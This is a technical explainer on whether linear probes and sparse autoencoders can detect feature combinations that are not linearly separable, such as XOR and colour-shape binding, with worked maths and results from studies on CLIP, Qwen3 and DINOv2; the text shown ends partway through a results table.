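# Can probes and sparse autoencoders detect combinations of features that are not linearly separable?

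## What it means for a combination of features to be invisible to a linear method

Linear probes and sparse autoencoders are tools for finding out what a neural network represents internally as it processes an input. Both look for concepts stored as directions in the network's internal states, and both have worked for many single concepts, such as gender or sentiment. But a network may also need to represent how concepts combine. To correctly describe a picture of a red square and a blue circle, for example, it needs some record of which colour belongs to which shape. That record may take a form that a search for directions would miss or misidentify.

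### Activations, features and directions

A neural network processes an input in layers, and each layer outputs a vector of d numbers, its activation. In the small language model Pythia-410M, the vector passed between layers has 1,024 numbers for each token (a word or piece of a word). A feature is a property of the input that the network may represent, such as "red" or "written in French". The term has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered defining a feature as any function of the input, or as any property that humans understand. They leaned towards a third definition, a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron.

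The idea that features are directions goes back to word embeddings, the vectors that language models assign to words. The difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" is close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", which suggests a direction for gender. Extended to a whole activation h, the idea is

h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + … + xₘvₘ

where vᵢ is the feature direction of feature i and xᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current input. This is linear encoding, and the linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks encode features this way. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found the term in two new papers in 2022 and in 447 in 2025. They separate a strong version, on which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples: some language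 models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which takes two dimensions. The weak version is hard to refute, because its defenders can always put a counterexample outside the "some". Researchers still do not agree on how to formulate the hypothesis, according to *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026).

The number of features m can be larger than d. At most d directions can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions, but the number that can be almost perpendicular grows exponentially with d. Superposition means using these slightly overlapping directions to store more features than dimensions. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network with five features and two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, it represented all five, with their directions arranged in a pentagon.

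To read feature i, one takes the inner product of h with vᵢ. Because the directions overlap, the result is xᵢ plus an unwanted term xⱼ(vⱼ·vᵢ) for every other active feature j, assuming each direction has length one. This interference stays small while few features are active, but it can make the reading inaccurate, so Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat linear encoding and linear recoverability as separate claims. Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, similarly point out that a boundary that is flat in terms of the features need not be flat in the activations.

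### Probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict a labelled property, leaving the network itself untouched. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, gave it the form softmax(Wh + b), where W and b are learned and softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities. For a yes-or-no property this reduces to one score,

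s(h) = w·h + c

with "yes" where s is positive. Training such a probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. That makes a failure easier to interpret than the failure of a deep network.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each activation from a few of them. The version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied to language models has, up to small differences of notation, these parts:

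- encoder: z = ReLU(Eh + e)
- decoder: ĥ = Dz + b
- loss: ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each entry of z is a latent, and the matching column of D is its direction. The first part of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, and the second pushes most latents to zero. Cunningham and colleagues set E to the transpose of D and left out b; later designs relax this and choose the active latents by other rules. The loss does not require a latent to match a feature of the network. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against taking an inactive latent as a sign that the information is missing, since a more specialised latent may be carrying it.

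Although they are trained differently, a single linear probe and a single latent with the ReLU encoder above both divide the space of activations in two along one flat boundary. The latent is active exactly where its entry of Eh + e is positive, and that entry is a score of the same form as s(h). A combination of features is invisible to a single probe or latent when no flat boundary separates the activations that have the combination from those that don't.

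### Why XOR has no flat boundary

Two sets of vectors are linearly separable if a single flat boundary can divide the space so that each set lies entirely on its own side. The boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a hyperplane in higher dimensions.

Let a be 1 if a picture contains something red and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if it contains something square and 0 otherwise. We can combine these bits with AND, which is 1 when both are 1, or with XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one is 1.

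| a | b | a AND b | a XOR b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

AND is linearly separable: the score a + b − 1.5 is positive at (1, 1) and negative at the other three points. For XOR, suppose that some score w₁a + w₂b + c did the job. It would have to satisfy

- at (0, 0): c < 0
- at (1, 0): w₁ + c > 0
- at (0, 1): w₂ + c > 0
- at (1, 1): w₁ + w₂ + c < 0

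The two "greater than" inequalities add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c > 0, and the two "less than" inequalities add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c < 0. They cannot both hold, so no such score exists.

A space with thousands of dimensions does not help by itself. Suppose a network encodes the two bits linearly, as h = h₀ + a·u + b·v, with a constant part h₀ and one direction for each bit. The score of any linear probe on h is then a(w·u) + b(w·v) plus a constant, so by the four inequalities the probe cannot compute XOR. It can get at most three of the four combinations right, for instance by computing "a or b". A probe trained with the usual cross-entropy loss on equal numbers of all four does worse, because XOR is uncorrelated with either bit. The best weights are therefore zero, and the probe outputs 50% for every input.

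Yet XOR is a simple function of the two bits and their product:

a XOR b = a + b − 2ab

With a third coordinate that holds ab, the score a + b − 2ab − 0.5 separates XOR perfectly. The network may provide this coordinate through a further component of the activation, ab·t, whose direction t lies outside the plane of u and v. Such a t is a conjunction direction, here for "red and square". Alternatively, the analyst may add the coordinate by using a quadratic probe, which multiplies pairs of coordinates of h before fitting its weights.

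If a linear probe correctly predicts the XOR of two bits on new examples of all four combinations, the activation must contain something that depends on the two bits jointly. If only a quadratic probe succeeds, the network may hold the two bits separately, and the probe may have combined them.

Separability also depends on what one counts as a feature. If a network has one direction for a and another for the XOR of a and b, a linear probe can read the XOR but fails on b, because b is the XOR of the other two. Elhage and colleagues make the general point that the choice of features determines whether a representation counts as linear.

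Whether a combination is linearly separable also depends on the set of inputs. If the data contain no picture with both a red thing and a square thing, XOR is the same as "a or b", and the score a + b − 0.5 separates it. Small samples can be separable whatever their labels, because a flat boundary in d dimensions can produce every possible labelling of d + 1 points in general position. A probe on Pythia-410M's 1,024-dimensional activations can therefore fit a thousand training examples perfectly even if the labels are random, so only accuracy on held-out examples is evidence of separability.

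Lee and colleagues give an older example of dependence on the data, in which vector arithmetic on GloVe word embeddings solved 75% of one set of "king is to queen" analogies but under 30% of a larger set. They propose that any claim of linear representation should name the model, layer, feature, input distribution and tolerated error. By that standard, "XOR is not linearly represented in this network" is incomplete because it omits the layer, the input distribution and the tolerated error.

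### Absent, hidden or readable

When a linear probe fails, the activation may hold no information about the property, or it may hold the information in a form that no linear probe can detect. People often confuse these two explanations.

Information about a property is absent when inputs that differ in that property produce the same activations. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such information as irrecoverable even with the optimal decoder. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with three feature directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active alone, a simple ReLU decoder recovers it exactly. When all three are active with equal strength, the directions cancel to zero. An input with no active features also produces zero, so no decoder can tell the two inputs apart from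 their activations.

If a network stores only two separate bits, its activations contain their XOR, but a linear probe can't read it. The four combinations of bits give four distinct activations, so a quadratic probe can recover the XOR. Alain and Bengio illustrate how information can be present but hard to use by comparing a photograph of a lion with a hexadecimal dump of the image file. The dump contains at least as much information, but a person needs the photograph to recognize the danger.

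A layer can make information easier to extract with a linear probe, but it cannot add information about the input that the previous layer lacked. This limit follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. When Alain and Bengio probed a handwritten-digit network before any training, the linear probes' error fell from 8% to 2% across its random layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU. The layers had only rearranged the activations so that flat boundaries separated the digits better.

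A successful linear probe shows that information is linearly readable, but does not establish that the network uses it. Lee and colleagues distinguish between forming a representation and using it, and a probe can test only whether the representation has formed.

A failed quadratic or deep probe rules out only the boundaries it could have learned from its training data, so the activations may still contain information about the combination. If inputs with different labels have identical activations, the information needed to tell them apart is absent, and one common way of combining features produces such identical activations.

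### Which feature goes with which

The simplest way to represent several things at once is to add their vectors. In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) point out that the sum doesn't record how those things are related. For example, a "duck" vector plus a "capybara" vector represents a scene with both animals, but the sum is the same whether the duck sits on the capybara or the capybara sits on the duck. They use the term "relational composition" for ways of combining features that keep such relations.

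Binding is the part of relational composition that records which features belong to the same object. Take one picture with a red square and a blue circle, and another with a blue square and a red circle. If the activation is the plain sum of the feature directions, both pictures give

h = v_red + v_blue + v_square + v_circle

Any probe, linear or not, is a function of h, so it gives the same output for two pictures with the same h. An SAE likewise gives them the same latents. No probe can recover the binding from the sum, whereas a nonlinear probe can still compute XOR from it. Huang and colleagues describe this distinction using a feature code, which lists the features present in a scene, and an object code, which lists the objects present, each object being a particular set of features. The object code determines the feature code, but the feature code doesn't determine the object code when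 two objects can swap a feature.

Pictures with a single object hide this, because if "red" and "square" are both present, the object must be a red square. A linear probe for "red square" then succeeds on the plain sum, since AND is linearly separable, but it has detected only the two features and not their binding. Swapped pairs like the two pictures above remove this shortcut. If the pictures in a pair differ only in the swap and a probe still tells them apart better than chance, the activation contains more than the sum.

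*Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (Fodor and Pylyshyn, 1988) raised this problem against neural networks as models of the mind. Suppose a network represents the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally as a set of features: John as agent, loves, Mary as patient, Bill as agent, hates, Sally as patient. The belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary yields the same set. Adding a separate feature for each combination, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", would distinguish the two beliefs, but it would require a conjunction direction for everything that might need one. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the number of basic features would then approach the number of sentences in the language. They cited an estimate that English has about as many well-formed twenty-word sentences as there have been seconds in the history of the universe.

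*Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures* (Smolensky, 1990) began as a response to this attack. Its method represents each pair, such as a role and its filler or a colour and its shape, by multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, and then sums these representations over the pairs. The two pictures get different sums because red is multiplied with square in one and with circle in the other. If the vectors are single bits a and b, their only product is ab, the same coordinate that makes XOR separable. The representation can become large, since vectors of n and m numbers need nm products.

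Wattenberg and Viégas applied this argument to interpretability. If networks bind features through products, or through other codes that go beyond a plain sum, some of what they represent could be "dark matter" that probes and dictionaries do not detect. They called their arguments conjectural and reported no experiments. *I Walk the Line* (2026) cites later work that found binding mechanisms in ordinary transformers, the standard design behind current language models, for vision, language and the two together. Some researchers had concluded that binding would need a specially designed architecture. These transformers represent more than the plain sum of features, and whether a probe or an SAE detects the additional information depends on how it is encoded.

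## The ways a network could combine features, and what each would look like to a probe or dictionary

If a linear probe can't recover which colour goes with which shape, the activation may be a plain sum of features, which doesn't record the pairing, or it may hold the pairing in a code that has to be read differently. A test should therefore start from a stated hypothesis about how the network combines features. Wattenberg and Viégas collected the main candidate methods, some of them decades old, and worked out how one could decode each.

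In the table below, x and y are each a sum of feature directions, and r is the vector that combines them. A, B, C and S are fixed matrices, P is a fixed reordering of a vector's entries, and ⊕ is XOR applied entry by entry. For codes that involve more than one token, tᵢ is the activation at token i and pⱼ is a vector that marks position j.

| Code | Formula | Reading rule |
|---|---|---|
| Additive matrix binding | r = Ax + By | r·(Avᵢ) gives the strength of feature i in x, and r·(Bvᵢ) its strength in y |
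| Outer product | r = xyᵀ | if y is known, ry = ‖y‖²x |
| Binary binding | r = x ⊕ P(y) | if y is known, r ⊕ P(y) = x |
| Pointer | r = tᵢ + Cpⱼ | read the position j from r, then look at token j |
| Shared identifier | Stᵢ ≈ Stⱼ if tokens i and j belong together | compare Stᵢ with Stⱼ |

### Additive binding and echo features

Additive matrix binding preserves order, which a plain sum loses, because Ax + By generally differs from Ay + Bx. Each matrix in effect defines a slot. If A and B are random rotations, the directions Avᵢ and Bvᵢ are all nearly perpendicular to one another, so the inner products in the table give the right strengths plus some interference. Longer lists need more slots, which increases the interference.

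Attention, the operation by which a transformer moves information between tokens, resembles this code. An attention head takes the activation at another token, multiplies it by a fixed matrix and adds the result to the current token's activation. Wattenberg and Viégas caution that the match is inexact. Real layers include nonlinear steps, each head's matrix passes on only part of the activation, and different heads may not write to well-separated directions.

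Under additive binding, a linear probe can detect whether the object in slot 1 is red, but it may be unable to detect whether the picture contains a red square. Suppose every picture has one red and one blue object, one of them a square and the other a circle, and either object may occupy slot 1. Let a be 1 if the object in slot 1 is red and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if it is square and 0 otherwise. The object in slot 2 then has the other colour and the other shape. The picture contains a red square when a and b are equal and a blue square when they differ, so the pairing is a XOR b. The activation is a constant plus a times one direction plus b times another, so a quadratic probe can detect the pairing but a linear probe cannot.

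An SAE would run into a different problem. Take m random feature directions, let each feature be active in x with probability 1/m, and draw y independently in the same way. The simplest additive code leaves x as it is:

z = x + Ay = Σ aᵢvᵢ + Σ bᵢAvᵢ

Here aᵢ is 1 if feature i is active in x and 0 otherwise, and bᵢ is defined the same way for y. For a random A, the vectors Avᵢ are nearly perpendicular to the vectors vᵢ. So z is a sparse sum of 2m directions, each active with probability 1/m, and it looks like the activation of a network with 2m unrelated features. A capable dictionary method will return all 2m directions, even though the network has only m concepts.

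Wattenberg and Viégas call vᵢ and Avᵢ echo features and treat the duplication as a kind of false positive. Each of the two latents correctly tracks the concept in one slot, but it is a mistake to count them as separate concepts. Three slots give 3m directions, and nested structures give more. If a network represents each parent in a binary tree as M₁c₁ + M₂c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are its children, a tree three levels deep has eight leaf positions, giving up to 8m directions for its leaves.

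### Outer products and the m² problem

The outer product xyᵀ is the table of products behind Smolensky's tensor product representation. Because it involves multiplication, one might expect a linear probe to fail on it, but the network has already done the multiplying. If the feature directions are perpendicular and of length one, then

vᵢᵀ r vⱼ = aᵢbⱼ

and the left side is a weighted sum of the entries of r, which is all that a linear probe computes. The picture with the red square and blue circle becomes v_red v_squareᵀ + v_blue v_circleᵀ. The probe v_redᵀ r v_square gives 1 for this picture and 0 for the swapped one, and it doesn't matter which object comes first.

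The directions need not be perpendicular. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) notes that when a code binds fillers to roles, each role is guaranteed an "unbinding" vector if the role vectors are linearly independent. Multiplying the representation by that vector returns the role's filler, so any linear probe on the filler can be combined with this multiplication to give a linear probe on the whole representation.

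"Compositional" and "not linearly separable" are therefore different properties. An uncompressed tensor product is compositional, but a linear probe can read its pairings. The two-slot additive code is a linear encoding, but it can still make "red square" impossible for any linear probe to detect.

Two vectors of n = 1,024 numbers have an outer product of n² = 1,048,576 numbers, so a network would have to compress it with a linear map π, giving r = π(xyᵀ). A well-known choice is circular convolution, which sums the n² products in n groups. Since π is linear, each pair of features still has its own direction, π(vᵢvⱼᵀ), but these directions now overlap. A linear probe can approximately read a pair if few pairs are active and the overlaps are small. Circular convolution gives the same result for (x, y) and (y, x), so schemes that use it usually bind each item to a role vector and add the results.

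There are many other ways to compress. *Optimal quadratic binding for relational reasoning in vector symbolic neural architectures* (Hiratani and Sompolinsky, 2022) compared codes in which each output is a weighted sum of products. With a large number of bound pairs, a random code of this type did as well as the carefully designed ones. So there is no obvious reason to expect a trained network to use circular convolution in particular, and failing to find it is only weak evidence against product codes in general.

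For a dictionary, the trouble is the number of directions. Writing x and y as sums of features gives

r = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢbⱼ π(vᵢvⱼᵀ)

which has m² possible directions. With m = 1,000, that is a million, compared with 2,000 for the two-slot additive code. If each feature is active once in a thousand activations, independently in x and y, a given pair is active once in a million. A sample of a million activations then contains about a thousand examples of each feature in x but, on average, one example of each pair. Seeing every pair about a thousand times would take a billion activations, and listing them all would take a million latents.

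Dictionaries therefore miss rare pairs, which Wattenberg and Viégas count among the "dark matter". In their example, "inspiring" and "architecture" may each be common enough for a dictionary to find, while "inspiring architecture" is not. A latent that is almost never active also does little to reduce an SAE's loss. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) describes an effect that would make this worse. Where extra latents can reduce the loss by covering a common, continuous feature more finely, an SAE may use them for that and miss rarer features. A supervised probe is less affected, because a researcher can write a thousand sentences about inspiring architecture to train it on.

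Common pairs of features may show up as unexpectedly specific latents. Wattenberg and Viégas point to a dictionary that Bricken and colleagues published in 2023. It had one latent for prepositions in scientific and statistical text and another for prepositions in discussions of poetry, but no single latent for English prepositions in general. A product code would produce such latents, but other things might too, and Wattenberg and Viégas offer this explanation only as speculation.

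If y can only be one of k fixed role vectors, then π(xyᵀ) is a fixed matrix times x for each role, which is additive matrix binding with k slots. In both codes, the number of directions is the number of fillers times the number of roles, which is 2m with two roles and m² when any feature can combine with any other.

To tell whether a network uses a small set of roles or combines features freely, one can train a linear probe to detect red in x while y holds some features, then test it while y holds others. Under additive binding, the direction for red in x is the same whatever y holds, so the probe should keep working. Under an outer product with nearly perpendicular feature directions, that direction changes with each new feature in y, so the probe should fall to about chance.

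### Codes that one vector does not reveal

In binary binding, each entry of r is the XOR of one entry of x and one entry of y. The reordering P is needed because XOR is symmetric. Without it, (x, y) and (y, x) would give the same r, and binding a vector to itself would give all zeros. If the entries of y are like independent coin flips, r alone contains no information about x, so even a perfect nonlinear probe would also need y to recover x. If x and y come from short lists of known vectors, each pair has a recognisable pattern, and there are again up to m² patterns for a dictionary to learn. Wattenberg and Viégas note that the method needs extremely large vectors and seems further from modern language models than the other codes.

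A pointer records where something is without copying the content. Suppose a text lists the contents of several boxes, and the token for a box holds a pointer to the word "map". A linear probe on that token could read the position of the word. A probe for "contains a map" would succeed only if the map were usually in the same position in the training texts, and shuffling the order would reveal this. An SAE would find latents for positions, which an analyst might dismiss as uninteresting.

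There is some evidence for pointers. Wattenberg and Viégas cite a 2024 study by Prakash and colleagues, who traced attention heads that seem to move positional information this way. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) found that CodeLlama-13B, a model trained on code, has two mechanisms for retrieving an object, one for objects in an initial description and one for objects that a later "put" operation introduces. Both pass positional information through the same subspaces. Replacing only the values in those subspaces at the last token with values from another text changed the model's answer about as much as replacing the whole activation.

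Shared identifiers are even harder to detect with a method that looks at one activation at a time. The model marks two tokens as belonging together by giving them similar vectors in some subspace. These vectors could be effectively random from one text to the next, as long as unrelated tokens get different ones. If they are, a linear probe or an SAE has no stable direction to learn. A quadratic probe that takes both tokens can still learn the comparison (Stᵢ)·(Stⱼ), because this is a weighted sum of products of one coordinate from each token. Feng and Steinhardt reported such identifiers in language models in 2023.

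### Directions that predict but do not control

Echo features could also explain why the best direction for predicting a network's behaviour is sometimes a poor one for changing it. Several studies had reported such cases, and Wattenberg and Viégas call them predict/control discrepancies. They illustrate the idea with a transformer layer that adds a transformed copy of the previous token to each token:

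t′ᵢ = tᵢ + Atᵢ₋₁

If the earlier layer has a direction v_tox for toxic content, the new layer has two, v_tox for the current token and Av_tox for the previous one. A probe trained on many tokens might learn v_tox + Av_tox, while one trained only on the last token of each prompt, which may be a harmless function word, might learn Av_tox alone. Both probes could predict toxicity well.

Suppose a researcher tries to make the model's output less toxic by subtracting the second probe's direction, Av_tox. This removes the record of the previous token but leaves v_tox in place. If the toxicity of the next word depends mostly on the current token, the subtraction will have little effect. The best intervention would probably subtract c₁v_tox + c₂Av_tox, with different weights c₁ and c₂ that the researcher would have to find by experiment. This example is hypothetical, and discrepancies can have other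 causes, such as a probe that has learned a spurious correlation.

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found a similar pattern in a real model, Qwen3-32B. They wrote 10,000 prompts that each describe eight characters, with one of 15 traits per character, and recorded the activation at the full stop of every sentence. Their probe consists of several linear classifiers and a learned rule for choosing among them. On the sentences about one character, the probe could decode that character's trait almost perfectly and the previous character's trait with high accuracy. It used different classifiers for the two, with almost uncorrelated weights (r = 0.11), as additive binding with a "current" and a "previous" slot predicts.

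They then used interchange interventions on short lists such as "Alice is tall. Bob is cool." For the question of whether anyone in the list is tall, they took activations from a list in which Alice is tall and put them into one in which she is funny. Replacing the activations on Alice's tokens moved the answer towards "yes". Replacing those on Bob's tokens had almost no effect, even though the probing results suggest that they also contain Alice's trait. The model does use this copy for another question, because replacing activations on the following character's tokens affected the answer to "who came after Alice?". So a direction that matters for one behaviour can be useless for steering another.

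### Pairing up echoes with a single map

Wattenberg and Viégas proposed a test for echo features. If they come from additive binding, the same matrix A should map every vᵢ to its echo. A single linear map that pairs up many apparently redundant latents would be strong evidence of additive binding, and would also help organise the dictionary.

The map should be fitted on some pairs and tested on others. In d dimensions, some matrix will map any d linearly independent directions to any d targets, so a perfect fit on 1,000 pairs in 1,024 dimensions is not evidence of a real relationship. If A is a rotation, it preserves angles, so two traits whose directions are similar in one slot should be equally similar in the other. This can be checked without fitting a map.

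No one appears to have published this test on SAE latents. The closest result is again from Bogdan and Lindsey, who computed the similarities among the 15 traits within each slot and correlated the two sets. A rotation would give a correlation of 1, but they found 0.34. This counts against a uniform rotation, although they compared probe weights, which need not equal the feature directions. It does not count against a general linear map, because 15 pairs are far too few to test one.

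Other work also suggests that a single map may be too simple. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) examined attention heads that copy information from the previous token and found that they largely seem to write to different subspaces. Their matrices would still add up to one matrix A if each head always gave the previous token the same weight, but attention weights depend on the input. Even the head with the strongest previous-token behaviour puts only around 60% of its attention on that token. The echo of a feature may therefore vary from text to text.

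*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) is more encouraging for the slot picture. It divides the activation space into subspaces without using labels. One 64-dimensional subspace held the previous token and almost nothing about the current one. Another was less clean, holding only the current token on some inputs but also two earlier tokens on another input.

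### Product codes in recurrent networks

The first strong evidence for a product code in trained networks came from recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time. McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs Implicitly Implement Tensor Product Representations*, trained such networks to compress a sequence of up to six digits into one vector and then reproduce it. They approximated that vector by

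M(flatten(Σ rᵢ ⊗ fᵢ))

where fᵢ is a learned vector for a digit, rᵢ is a learned vector for its role, ⊗ is the outer product, "flatten" turns the table of products into one long vector, and M is a learned matrix. The analyst has to choose the roles in advance. McCoy and colleagues tried six schemes, including position from the left, position from the right, both positions together, and a "bag of words" in which every digit has the same role.

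To score a scheme, they gave the approximated vectors to the network's own decoder, without retraining it, and measured how often it produced the right sequence. For the standard network, roles that combine both positions scored over 99%. Position from the left scored 87%, position from the right 11%, and the bag of words 0%. Decoder accuracy is better evidence than a good numerical fit because it shows that the approximation keeps the information the decoder uses. But it doesn't show that the network uses a tensor product in particular, because with a fixed list of roles and a learned M, the formula is equivalent to additive binding with one matrix per role.

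The results also depended on the task. When the network had to sort the digits, so their original order was irrelevant, the bag of words scored 89% and the best scheme 92%. A bag of words also came close to matching four networks trained on real sentences, and structured roles improved the match only modestly. McCoy and colleagues concluded that recurrent networks learn compositional representations only when the task requires them. None of the six schemes fit one network, which read and wrote the digits in both directions. It may have used a role scheme that nobody tried, a different code, or no systematic code.

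Several 2026 papers extended the approach. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* adopts the tensor product as a general hypothesis about language models and derives various existing interpretability methods from it. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* uses a version with a learned linear transformation, much like M. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* turns the idea into a probe.

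### CLIP, from a bag of concepts to a sum of objects

CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, trained so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. *Does CLIP Bind Concepts?* (Lewis, Nayak and colleagues, 2022) tested it on computer-generated pictures of coloured shapes. With one object in the picture, CLIP chose the right label, such as "red cube", for 92% of the test images. With two objects, and wrong options that swapped their colours, it was right for 31%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five options. On spatial relations such as "cube behind sphere" it scored 0%, always choosing a caption with the right two objects and the wrong relation.

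Lewis and colleagues also replaced CLIP's text network with explicit binding codes and trained the codes to match CLIP's image vectors. A role-filler code with circular convolution reached 81% on single objects but only 20% on two objects and 23% on relations, which is about chance. They concluded that CLIP's image vectors behave like a "bag of concepts". However, all of these tests compare an image with a text, so a failure could mean either that the image vector lacks the binding or that the text vector encodes it differently.

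Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) separated these two explanations in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They trained linear probes to name the colour of a given object, such as the cube, from the image vector alone or the text vector alone. On pictures with two objects and eight possible colours, the probes were right 96% of the time for images and 100% for text. On the same dataset, CLIP itself chose between the right caption and the swapped one with 56% accuracy, close to chance. Both vectors therefore contained the binding in a form that a linear probe could read.

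The proper baseline for those probes is higher than the 12% expected from random guessing. A probe that detects which two colours are present, but not which object has which, can reach 50%. Koishigarina and colleagues trained versions of CLIP's networks to recognise attributes without linking them to objects, and linear probes on these reached 66% for images and 85% for text. Probes on the original CLIP still score clearly higher, but their lead over these baselines is smaller than their lead over random guessing.

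In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) then asked what code the probes were reading. They estimated a vector for each object, such as "red cube", by averaging over scenes that contain it. The sum of two object vectors accounted for 75% of the variance in image vectors on their main dataset and 90% in text vectors. When they subtracted one object's vector from a scene's vector and added another's, the result behaved like the vector of a scene with the first object replaced by the second.

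They also removed parts of the image vectors and retrained the probes. Removing the average vectors for single concepts, such as "red", reduced accuracy on concepts from 94% to 5%, but accuracy on objects only from 96% to 85%. Removing the object vectors reduced both to 2% or less. So the object vectors contain something beyond the sum of their concepts, which makes them close to conjunction directions. Part of this may come from the architecture alone, since probes on an untrained image network identified objects with 71% accuracy.

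CLIP does not seem to build these object vectors by a simple rule. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's scene vectors from a list of the concepts in each object, then tested them on objects left out of training. The predicted vectors had the right concepts in most cases, but for image vectors they had the right objects less than 20% of the time. A formula with products of concept vectors predicted the objects no better. If CLIP has in effect memorised a separate vector for each combination, its image and text networks share no rule for building them, which may be why matching between the two fails.

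Transformers can learn such a rule. Uselis and colleagues trained CLIP-like models from scratch on synthetic scenes, and with enough variety in the training data, the models recognised combinations that were not in it. With 400 possible objects, the training data had to include about half of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was generally enough, though with 125,000 the jump to near-perfect accuracy came between 30% and 40%. A formula with entry-by-entry products of concept vectors (a compressed outer product) could predict these models' scene vectors well enough to identify the objects, but a purely additive formula could not. Across roughly 500 trained models, those that generalised best were also those the product formula fitted best.

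## Measuring which features belong together within one vector

The probes on CLIP showed that a single vector can record which colour belongs to which object, at least in pictures with two objects. But accuracy is an awkward measure of binding, because the score a probe can reach from the features alone changes with the number of objects. Huang and colleagues instead measure binding in bits, so they can subtract what the features alone explain.

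### Binding information

Here the feature code F and the object code O are lists of zeros and ones, marking which colours and shapes, and which objects, are present in an image. Let Z be the activation. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about the object code, in bits, before one sees the activation, and H(O|Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Binding information is the difference:

I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)

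Part of this is information about features, because anyone who knows the objects also knows which features are present. Huang and colleagues therefore define a second quantity, I(O;Z|F), which is what the activation adds for someone who already knows the feature code. It has a simple form:

I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)

The proof uses the chain rule of information theory, which gives the mutual information between Z and the pair (O, F) as I(F;Z) + I(O;Z|F). Because O determines F, this mutual information also equals I(O;Z). Setting the two expressions equal and rearranging gives the result.

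For example, suppose a dataset has only two pictures, equally common: a red square with a blue circle, and a blue square with a red circle. Both have the same feature code, so H(F) = 0, and H(O) is one bit. I(O;Z|F) is zero if the activation is a plain sum of feature directions, and one bit if the two pictures produce different activations.

### From a probe's loss to bits

H(O|Z) is unknown, but any probe that outputs probabilities gives an upper bound on it. The probe's cross-entropy loss is the average of −log₂ q(o|z), where q(o|z) is the probability it gave to the true object code. This loss splits into two parts:

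loss = H(O|Z) + D

D measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones and is never negative, so H(O) − loss is a lower bound on I(O;Z). A better probe brings this estimate closer to I(O;Z), but on new images the estimate can exceed I(O;Z) only through sampling error.

The bound is only as accurate as the value used for H(O). *Cosine Misleads* (2026) applies the same formula to questions whose four possible answers are not equally common in its data. Treating the answers as equally common would have raised every estimate by 0.119 nats, or about 0.17 bits.

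A weak probe may greatly underestimate I(O;Z). *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) defines a separate quantity for the information that a restricted family of predictors can extract. For example, an encrypted message contains full information about the original, but almost none that a reader without the key can use. Linear, quadratic and deep probes therefore measure different quantities, and only an ideal probe would measure I(O;Z).

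### Eighteen objects in one summary vector

Huang and colleagues generated images from 8 colours and 8 shapes, which gives 64 possible objects. For each image they picked 6 colours and 6 shapes at random, then chose 18 of the 36 possible combinations so that every picked colour and shape appeared at least once. They placed the objects at random without overlap.

There are 784 possible feature codes. The training images used 522 of them, and the validation and test images used 131 each, with no overlap. A probe therefore can't succeed on the 9,800 test images by memorising scenes. On the test set H(F) is log₂ 131, or 7.0 bits. Each feature code allows about 8 billion object codes, which adds 32.9 bits, so H(O) is 39.9 bits.

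The network was DINOv2-Large, a vision transformer trained without captions. It cuts an image into patches and computes one vector for each, plus a "summary token" for the whole image. Huang and colleagues trained 64 probes on the summary token, one per possible object, and added up their losses. Because the objects in an image are not independent, each probe also received the correct answers for the objects earlier in the list. They compared three families of probe:

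- linear: a weighted sum of the entries of x
- quadratic: xᵀWx + b
- deep: a network with four layers of 1,024 units

where x is the summary token joined to the earlier answers. The table gives the test results in bits, with percentages of the 32.9 bits that the feature code leaves open. The last column is a more cautious figure that follows from the published losses.

| Probe | Loss on objects | I(O;Z) | I(O;Z∣F), as published | I(O;Z∣F), lower bound |
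|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, summary token | 34.2 | 5.7 | 0.3 (0.8%) | none |
| Quadratic, summary token | 22.0 | 17.9 | 12.5 (37.9%) | 10.9 |
| Deep, summary token | 20.6 | 19.4 | 13.9 (42.4%) | 12.4 |
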